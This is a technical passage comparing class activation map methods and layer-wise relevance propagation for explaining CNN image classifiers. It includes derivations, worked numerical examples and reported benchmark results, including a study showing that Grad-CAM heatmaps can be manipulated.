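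$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

This is gradient × input applied to the feature maps. For networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, Draelos and Carin prove that the heatmap highlights exactly the cells that raise the class score. The score of such a network is

$$y_c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = w_{ij}^k$$

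Before the ReLU, a cell's value is therefore $\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k$, the amount the cell adds to the score. These values sum to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces $w_{ij}^k$ with its average over the cells, which the network does not use to compute the score.

Many ordinary image classifiers, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, average each feature map before the final layer. In these networks, HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM and CAM. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree whatever comes after the pooling, because the pooling passes the same gradient to every cell, so averaging the gradient at the last layer loses nothing. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared the two methods on ImageNet photographs, mostly with networks that end in pooling. The heatmaps' overlap with the objects' boxes was the same to two decimal places, at 38.76% for the loosest of three thresholds.

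Draelos and Carin had to build networks without pooling to see any difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. For the ResNet, the average distance between the two methods' heatmaps ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. They present this as a test of correctness, but HiResCAM passes with a distance of zero because the test uses the HiResCAM map itself as the correct answer. The distances therefore measure how much the methods differ, and the argument that HiResCAM is correct depends on the proof.

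Workers on Mechanical Turk also compared 250 pairs of heatmaps. They more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder for all 20, and more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, with 31.8% compared with 29.1% for the ResNet and 29.4% compared with 28.9% for the DenseNet.

This smoothing is useful for finding rough outlines of objects. It could also make an explanation more reliable if the differences in the gradient between cells were only noise, since averaging over the 196 cells of a 14 × 14 feature map would reduce independent noise by a factor of 14. But when a single fully connected layer computes the score from the feature map, these differences come from the weights that produced the score, so smoothing them away makes the explanation less faithful.

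In chest scans, the extra spread could mislead a doctor into thinking that a network relied on the wrong part of the scan when it may not have. Draelos and Carin show examples in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

The guarantee doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or heatmaps from earlier layers. A small example shows how it can fail. Let the score be $\max(0, a - b) + \max(0, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two cells with values 3 and 2. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so HiResCAM assigns the whole score of 3 to $a$. But removing $a$ lowers the score only to 2, because the first term falls to 0 and the second stays at 2. The gradient describes the network with the neurons that are active for this image, and removing a cell can change which ones are active.

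### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep the formula $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$ and change the channel weights. XGrad-CAM still averages the gradient, but it counts each cell in proportion to its activation:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}\, G_{ij}^k$$

Cells where the map is zero no longer affect the average. In the worked example, the first channel weight rises from 0.5 to 1, and the heatmap becomes

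$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its values add up to 6, the full score. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) says that XGrad-CAM was designed to have this property, known as conservation. But the bottom right still counts as support, which is unavoidable with one weight per map.

Grad-CAM++ addresses a different problem, which arises when a photograph contains several objects of the same class or an object with several separate parts. Suppose one feature map responds to a small cat in one of 16 cells, another responds to a large cat in four cells, and all these activations and their gradients are 1 and everything else is 0. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 1/16 and 4/16, so the small cat appears four times fainter. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replace the plain average with a weighted sum of the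 positive gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^k\,\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right), \qquad a_{ij}^k = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k \dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

A ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so the second and third derivatives of its class score are zero. The method therefore takes $Y = e^{y_c}$. Each further derivative then brings in another factor of $G_{ij}^k$, and the fraction simplifies to

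$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2 + G_{ij}^k \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}$$

Apart from a common factor, the weight for the small cat is now 1/3 and the weight for the large cat is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, so the small cat is fainter by only a factor of two.

When the product in the denominator is well below 2, though, the fraction is close to 1/2 everywhere, and the formula amounts to averaging the positive gradients. In a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer, this product is the feature map's contribution to the class score. Hundreds of maps contribute to that score, so most contributions are probably small. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) makes this claim and also reports that some software called "Grad-CAM" averages only positive gradients. Dropping the negative gradients discards evidence against the class, such as the −1 in the worked example.

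LayerCAM also keeps only positive gradients, but it applies them cell by cell:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}(G_{ij}^k)\, A_{ij}^k\right)$$

LayerCAM can use the finer detail of earlier layers because a vertical edge can count toward "cat" on the cat but not on the door frame. In the worked example, LayerCAM gives 6 and 2 in the top row and zeros below, the same as HiResCAM after its ReLU. The two methods differ where evidence conflicts. If one feature map adds 5 to the score at a cell and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM shows 0 there and LayerCAM shows 5.

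Score-CAM gets its channel weights from masked images instead of gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, pass the class scores of these images through a softmax:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_m e^{\beta_m}}, \qquad \beta_k = y_c(x \odot H^k) - y_c(x_b)$$

Here $H^k$ is feature map $k$, enlarged to the size of the image $x$ and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $x_b$ is a baseline image. The weights are based on the network's scores for altered images, which are more direct evidence than a gradient. But softmax makes every weight positive, so no feature map can count against the class. It also exaggerates differences between scores. A map whose masked image scores 5 points higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

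Score-CAM needs a separate forward pass for each feature map, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, so Grad-CAM takes far less compute for someone checking thousands of images. But HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM take about as little compute as Grad-CAM, so saving compute isn't a reason to prefer the plain average to them.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

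Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these methods on a network for which part of the correct explanation is known. They removed the last pooling layer of a VGG-16 and cut the connections from the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in its last feature maps to the next layer. The cut connections stayed at zero during training, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect any class score. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

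They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part that the network couldn't see. They assembled the first set from ImageNet photographs and generated the second with DALL·E 3. For each heatmap, they divided the length of the vector of values in the unseen part by the length for the whole map. A faithful heatmap would score 0, and one with the same value everywhere would score about 49%:

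| Method | Assembled photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Every method that uses one weight per feature map highlights the unseen animal to some extent. A filter for fur responds to both animals, and its weight comes entirely from the visible one but applies to the whole map. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as violating the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the output get a value of zero. To fix this, it proposes averaging the gradient separately for each cell, over a series of steps from a blank feature map to the real one.

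Few real networks have such a sharp boundary, so the percentages don't measure the error in an ordinary VGG-16. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a network with random weights, one linear layer and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive in the unseen part wherever the image isn't black. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained network. With random weights, the sum inside the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive.

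HiResCAM scores 0 because the gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected cells. But its heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and only the bottom 24% cannot affect the class score. The pixels in between do affect it, and HiResCAM misses them because of a second assumption, which it shares with Grad-CAM and all the variants above.

### From cells to pixels

In VGG-16, a cell of the last feature maps can depend on a region of 196 × 196 pixels in the 224 × 224 image. The region is this large because each 3 × 3 filter takes in the neighbouring cells of the layer below, and the network has 13 convolutional layers with four pooling layers between them. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image places each cell over a square of only 16 × 16 pixels, as if the cell depended on those pixels alone.

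The gap in the masked network arises because the lowest connected row of cells, around pixel row 72, can respond to pixels down to row 170, while the enlarged HiResCAM map stops at row 88. Pixels near the centre of a cell's region usually affect the cell most because more paths lead from them to it. Enlargement relies on this, but the enlarged map may still be a poor approximation in a deep network.

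Zhang and Günther tested the assumption with a method called FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation). To find out which pixels a cell depends on, FAME changes the image in up to 500 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the activations of all feature maps at that cell:

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|}, \qquad \nabla = \frac{\partial}{\partial \bar{x}}\sum_k |A_{ij}^k(\bar{x})|$$

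The step size $\eta$ is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The final change in each pixel, after slight blurring, shows how much that pixel affects the cell. Zhang and Günther repeated this for every cell of the 7 × 7 grid at the top of several networks.

In a 101-layer ResNet given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In networks for recognising faces, the cells of the shallowest network depended on roughly the pixels beneath them. In the 50- and 101-layer networks, the cells depended on larger regions that had shifted, so cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map that highlights the top edge of the picture could therefore reflect evidence from the eyes or nose.

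Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged heatmaps are unreliable for deep networks. They support this with pictures of individual cells but don't measure how far or how often the regions shift. Also, FAME finds the pixels that most easily suppress a cell. This is closer to sensitivity than to contribution, so those pixels may not be the ones that activated the cell. The result is a good reason not to read a Grad-CAM map too precisely, but it doesn't show how wrong a typical map is.

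The face networks also have the averaging problem, because they pass every cell of the feature maps to the next layer without pooling. FAME avoids both problems by working on the pixels directly, but it took 2,116 seconds to explain 700 pairs of faces, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM. Deep Taylor decomposition also continues to the pixels, so it doesn't need to enlarge its heatmap.

### Changing the heatmap without changing the predictions

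Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its Grad-CAM maps show almost anything. The simplest version of their attack also works on the 2 × 2 example. Add a third feature map that has 50 in the bottom left and 0 elsewhere for every image. Give its cells a weight of 10 each, and add a bias of −500. The additions cancel, so the score is still 6, but the new map has a channel weight of 10 and Grad-CAM gives

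$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 500 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After rescaling, only the bottom left cell is visible. HiResCAM has the same problem because it also assigns 500 to that cell, though its values still add up to 506, the score minus the bias, as guaranteed. The problem arises because both methods measure contributions from a reference value of zero, and this feature map is never zero.

Viering and colleagues altered a VGG-16 in four ways. The first two produced the same heatmap for every image, either uniform or a smiley face. The third used a small network with random weights to generate a different meaningless map for each image. To give this map a large gradient, they connected it to the class scores through a sawtooth function, which repeatedly climbs steeply and drops back to zero. The function adds at most 0.01 to a score, and it adds the same amount to every class, so the ranking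 of the classes doesn't change.

The fourth version produced normal heatmaps unless the picture contained a small smiley sticker, which the heatmap then highlighted. Someone checking heatmaps of ordinary photographs would not have noticed the change. The original network classified 71.592% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, and the four altered versions scored either the same or 71.594%, a difference due to rounding.

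Viering and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM fails implementation invariance, which requires the same explanation for any two networks that always give the same outputs. This may be too strict for a method that explains a network through its internal layers, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. But the added feature map doesn't help tell one class from another, so no reasonable explanation would rank it as the most important.

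They also say that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained networks, and that anyone who inspected the altered architecture could discover the changes. They expect a similar attack could work without changing the architecture, but didn't demonstrate one. The risk is therefore greatest for people who download a network or pay someone else to train it, and use its heatmaps to decide whether to trust it.

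## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its algebraic link to Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time until every pixel has a share of it, so unlike Grad-CAM, it has no coarse map to enlarge. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), and several of them proposed deep Taylor decomposition later that year as a way to derive formulas for it. In a ReLU network, both Grad-CAM and the simplest version of LRP are built from activations and gradients.

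### From the class score to the pixels

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the activation of every neuron. To explain the score for class $c$:

1. Set the relevance of that class's output neuron to its score before softmax, and the relevance of every other output neuron to zero.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in the layer below, using a relevance rule.
3. At each neuron in the layer below, add up the amounts that come from the neurons above it. The sum is its relevance.
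4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the pixels.

Let $R_k$ be the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ the part of it that goes to input $i$. Bach and colleagues require that

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$$

By the first equation, a neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has. By the second, an input's relevance comes only from the neurons above it. Adding up over a whole layer gives

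$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k$$

so the total is the same in every layer and equals the class score. This property is conservation.

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, 3a - 2b)$ outputs 4 when $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If its relevance is also 4, dividing it equally gives each input 2. Dividing it in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, 6 and −2, gives 3 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. Both divisions conserve relevance, but both assign $b$ positive relevance even though it lowers the output.

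Bach and colleagues use the second division as a counterexample, because it gives every input the same sign as the score. They suggest also requiring that an input with a larger positive contribution never get a smaller share. Equal division still satisfies this requirement, since the requirement allows ties. If every layer divided relevance equally, the heatmap would have the same pattern for every image, determined only by which neurons are connected.

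Bach and colleagues therefore describe LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. The heatmap depends on the relevance rule used.

### Four rules applied to one neuron

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution to the neuron. Let $x_i$ be the activation of input $i$, $w_{ik}$ its weight, $z_{ik} = x_i w_{ik}$ its contribution and $b_k$ the neuron's bias. Then

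$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{s_k} R_k, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i'} z_{i'k} + b_k$$

In the example, the contributions 6 and −2 add up to 4, so $a$ gets 6/4 of the relevance and $b$ gets −2/4. With a relevance of 4, these shares are 6 and −2.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If $b$ were 2.9, the contributions would be 6 and −5.8, with a sum of 0.2. For a neuron with a relevance of 4, LRP-0 would then assign 120 to $a$ and −116 to $b$. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

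$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{s_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(s_k)} R_k$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the values 120 and −116 shrink to 20 and about −19.3. In the original example, where $b = 1$, the denominator is 5, so $a$ gets 4.8 and $b$ gets −1.6. These add up to 3.2, which is 0.8 less than the original relevance of 4.

The loss is partly intentional. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a neuron whose contributions sum to 4 passes on 80% of its relevance, and one whose contributions sum to 0.1 passes on only 9%. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues note that this removes relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which makes the heatmap sparser. Although 1 is a large value for a term meant only to prevent division by zero, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation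 methods* used it in the fully connected layer of networks that classify tissue images.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_k \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ik}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the input $a$ gets the whole relevance of 4 and $b$ gets nothing. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, $a$ gets 8 and $b$ gets −4. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), $\beta$ controls how much inhibition enters the heatmap.

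But $\beta$ also fixes the total amount of negative relevance, whatever the network computed. If $b$ were only 0.1, it would lower the neuron's output from 6 to 5.8. If the neuron's relevance were also 5.8, LRP-0 would give $b$ a relevance of −0.2, while the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1$ would give it −5.8. So a strongly negative area in an alpha-beta heatmap may reflect very weak evidence against the class.

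The version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ avoids this by ignoring negative contributions. For non-negative inputs, it is the same as the z+ rule from deep Taylor decomposition. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that it is also the same as excitation backprop, the method behind c-MWP, which was compared with Grad-CAM in the pointing game.

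The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues added in 2019, is a compromise. It strengthens positive weights and keeps the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'k} + \gamma w_{i'k}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+} R_k$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the weights 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, so the contributions are 12 and −2, and $a$ gets 12/10 of the relevance and $b$ gets −2/10. The rule is the same as LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ as $\gamma$ grows. Weak negative contributions get little negative relevance under the $\gamma$ rule, whereas $\beta$ fixes their total share regardless of their strength.

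| Rule | Relevance of $a$ | Relevance of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |

None of these pairs matches the effects of removing each input. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the neuron's output from 4 to 0, and setting $b$ to zero raises it from 4 to 6, so the effects are 4 and −2. LRP-0 matches the effect for $b$, and the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ matches the effect for $a$. No rule that conserves relevance can match both, because its relevances must add up to the output of 4, while the two effects add up to 2.

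A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. Max pooling passes all the relevance to the cell with the largest value, and average pooling works like a layer with equal positive weights. People often use different rules at different depths of the network.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* stresses that LRP, unlike backpropagation during training, does not use gradients. In a ReLU network, however, LRP-0 gives exactly the same heatmap as gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Not Just A Black Box*. Ancona and colleagues later proved a more general result, and they also credit Kindermans and colleagues with a proof from 2016.

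The argument works down from the top. The class score is a weighted sum of the activations below it plus a bias, so LRP-0 gives each of those neurons its activation times its weight. The weight is the gradient, so the claim holds for that layer. Now suppose that it holds for some layer, so that every neuron $k$ in it has relevance $R_k = x_k\, \partial y_c / \partial x_k$. An active ReLU neuron has $x_k = s_k$, so the denominator of LRP-0 cancels with the activation. An inactive one has no relevance to pass on. For a neuron $i$ in the layer below, this gives

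$$R_i = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} \frac{x_i w_{ik}}{s_k}\, x_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_k} = x_i \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{ik} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_k} = x_i \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The last step uses the chain rule and the fact that a ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 when inactive. The claim therefore also holds for the layer below and, by the same argument, for every layer down to the pixels.

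For example, let the score be $h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1 = \max(0, 3a - 2b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a + b)$. At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the hidden neurons output 4 and 3, so the score is 1 and their relevances are 4 and −3. LRP-0 splits the relevance of 4 into 6 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, and the relevance of −3 into −2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. The totals are 4 for $a$ and −3 for $b$. Near this input, the score equals $2a - 3b$, so gradient × input also gives 4 and −3.

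If every layer uses LRP-0, the cancellation also means that the rule's instability is only a numerical problem. A neuron whose input contributions sum to nearly zero has a small activation, so its relevance is small too, unless the gradient is very large. Directly computing gradient × input avoids the division.

The proof depends on how LRP-0 treats biases. Take the neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b + 1)$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so that its output is 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. If the denominator includes the bias, LRP-0 assigns 6 to $a$ and −2 to $b$, as gradient × input does, and the remaining 1 to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the inputs get 7.5 and −2.5, which add up to 5 but no longer equal gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, but the proofs allow biases as long as the denominator includes them.

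Ancona and colleagues show that for any activation function $f$, LRP with a negligible epsilon is gradient × input with each derivative $f'(s)$ replaced by the ratio $f(s)/s$. For ReLU, the derivative and the ratio are equal. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at zero, they can be very different. At $s = 0.01$, the derivative is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, LRP with the epsilon rule didn't produce meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect these large ratios were the cause.

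Because of the equivalence, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient × input. In the earlier example of a score that flattens out, $1 - \max(0, 1 - a)$, the hidden neuron is inactive at $a = 2$, so it receives no relevance and the whole score of 1 goes to the output neuron's bias. The other three rules don't help, because they also assign no relevance to inactive neurons.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated DNA. They trained a network to recognise sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns. Gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, so a neuron with zero activation can still contribute to the explanation. The network's activation functions were piecewise linear, so LRP-0 would have missed GATA too. This is a single example chosen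 by DeepLIFT's developers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

LRP-0 heatmaps are also noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, which change abruptly between nearly identical images. They recommend using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of a network.

### From LRP-0 to Grad-CAM

The proofs of this equivalence don't deal with Grad-CAM, but they lead to it in a few steps. The argument that LRP-0 equals gradient × input holds at every layer, so we can stop at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Let $G_{ij}^k$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to $A_{ij}^k$, the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The relevance of that value is then

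$$R_{ij}^k = A_{ij}^k\, G_{ij}^k$$

Adding up the relevance over all feature maps gives one value for each location:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ij}^k\, G_{ij}^k$$

This is the HiResCAM heatmap before its ReLU. Replacing each gradient with the channel weight $\alpha_k^c$, its average over the feature map, and then setting negative values to zero gives Grad-CAM:

$$L_{ij}^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k A_{ij}^k\, \alpha_k^c\right)$$

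In the 2 × 2 example from the discussion of averaging, LRP-0 gives the first feature map relevances of 6 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and gives the second a relevance of 2 in the top right. These add up to the score of 6, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 4. Averaging the gradient breaks conservation here, and in other cases Grad-CAM's ReLU also breaks it by removing negative relevance.

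The derivation requires the same conditions as the equivalence, but only above the chosen layer. The activation functions there must be ReLUs, every layer must use LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator, and the relevance must start from the score before softmax. The layers below can contain anything, because both calculations stop at the chosen layer.

A ResNet meets these conditions at its last convolutional layer, where averaging the gradient leaves it unchanged, so Grad-CAM at that layer is the positive part of the LRP-0 relevance map. In the toy network for cats and dogs, the Grad-CAM values for "cat" before the ReLU were 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the cat score of 2.

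In VGG-16, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, so the two maps generally differ. The choice of rule matters too. If the linear layer in the 2 × 2 example used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the positive contributions 6 and 2 would share the score of 6, giving

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map also adds up to 6 but doesn't show the evidence against the class in the bottom right. As Sarpong and Commey note, the equivalence with gradient × input fails when different layers use different rules. The link to Grad-CAM therefore doesn't hold for most published LRP heatmaps, and Grad-CAM can't be used to approximate them with less computation.

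### Feature maps weighted by relevance

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but weights each map by its relevance under LRP instead of its average gradient. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid shattered gradients, which could make Grad-CAM's weights unreliable. Score-CAM also avoids gradients, but they report that it is usually more than 500 times slower than Relevance-CAM.

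The benefit must come from the choice of relevance rule. In a ReLU network, the relevance under LRP-0 is the activation times the gradient, so weights based on it would contain the same shattered gradients.

Weighting by relevance also leaves the problem of using one weight per map. In the 2 × 2 example, the feature maps have total LRP-0 relevances of 4 and 2. With these totals as weights, the heatmap is

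$$4A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right, which lowered the score, now ties for the highest value. The values add up to 20 rather than the score of 6 because activation counts twice, once in the relevance and once in the feature map.

Under the conditions above, XGrad-CAM's weight for each channel is the feature map's total LRP-0 relevance divided by its total activation. XGrad-CAM therefore spreads each map's relevance over the map's cells in proportion to their activation, so the XGrad-CAM values add up to the score in this example.

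By contrast, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider LRP's heatmaps detailed but not faithful enough, and class activation maps too coarse. Their method, FG-CAM, extends class activation mapping to produce finer maps.

### Running LRP on new architectures

Grad-CAM needs only gradients, which every deep learning library computes automatically. LRP needs a rule for each type of layer, so someone has to write new rules whenever a new type appears. Zennit, a widely used LRP library for PyTorch, attaches its rules to whole layers and needs extra configuration for unfamiliar architectures.

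*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead attaches the rules to basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Its system, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for backpropagation. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covers 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, from VGG-16 to language and speech models. This figure counts only operations that have a rule, so it isn't evidence that the resulting heatmaps are faithful.

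The main difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The derivative of $p + q$ with respect to either term is 1, so PyTorch doesn't keep $p$ and $q$, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing terms. It then passes on the delayed relevance. VGG-16 needs 32 promises for its 90 operations.

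Lee and Millan Arias describe dividing the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the terms are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, the terms receive 3 and 1. Bach and colleagues used this division as a counterexample, and it counts a term that lowers the sum as support. This could matter in ResNets, which repeatedly add the output of one branch to that of another.

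Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP and Zennit on VGG-16 by blurring pixels in order of relevance, and compared the effect of starting with the most relevant pixels with that of starting with the least relevant. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69, where higher is better. DynamicLRP was slower, at 21.8 iterations a second compared with 29.4, and used more graphics memory, at 2.3 GB compared with 1.4 GB. The gain on VGG-16 is small, so the main reason to use DynamicLRP is that it also works on networks for which nobody has written layer rules.

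Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, change the network's representation before applying LRP. They split a trained ReLU network into two streams whose weights are all non-negative and whose difference is the original output. The split relies on the identity

$$\max(0, p - q) = \max(p, q) - q$$

For the two-input neuron, $p = 3a = 6$ and $q = 2b = 2$, so the streams carry 6 and 2, and their difference is the neuron's usual output, 4. If $a$ were 0, the original neuron would output 0, but both streams would carry 2, so the split preserves information that is lost when the original neuron is inactive.

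Their method, SplitLRP, applies the epsilon rule with a tiny epsilon to these streams, starting from the positive stream's output. Since no contribution is negative, nothing cancels, and the gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ would give practically the same result.

SplitLRP also assigns relevance to $a$ where the score $1 - \max(0, 1 - a)$ flattens out. At $a = 2$, the positive stream ends at 3 and the negative stream at 2. Of the 3 in the positive stream, 1 goes to the bias and 2 to $a$, which had no relevance under LRP-0. These values add up to 3, but the score is 1. SplitLRP conserves the output of the positive stream, so its values aren't shares of the class score.

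Zimmermann and Loho tested SplitLRP on 566 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. On VGG-16, the highest value of its map fell on the object in 87% of the images, compared with 68% for the gamma rule at the pixels. They also replaced the most relevant pixels with the image's average colour and measured how fast the class score fell. SplitLRP scored 1.47, a random heatmap 1.59 and the gamma rule 1.92, where higher means a faster fall. Changing random pixels scattered over the whole image may disturb a network more than changing one compact area, so the random score isn't a strict minimum.

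On an 18-layer ResNet, the gamma rule did better than SplitLRP on both tests, scoring 85% to SplitLRP's 59% for locating the object and 1.74 to 0.70 for replacing pixels. These numbers don't support Zimmermann and Loho's description of SplitLRP as competitive on faithfulness.

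## Deep Taylor decomposition: relevance rules derived from one expansion per neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation fixes the total relevance at each layer but leaves open how to divide it. Montavon and colleagues describe the early rules for dividing it as mainly heuristic. They developed deep Taylor decomposition to derive rules from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. A single expansion of a whole network gives poor heatmaps, so the method uses a separate expansion for each neuron.

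### One expansion for the whole network

Let $f(x)$ be the class score for an image $x$ with pixels $x_p$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a root point, here an image for which the score is zero. Expanding $f$ around the root gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{f(\tilde{x})}_{0} + \sum_p \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p)}_{R_p} + \varepsilon$$

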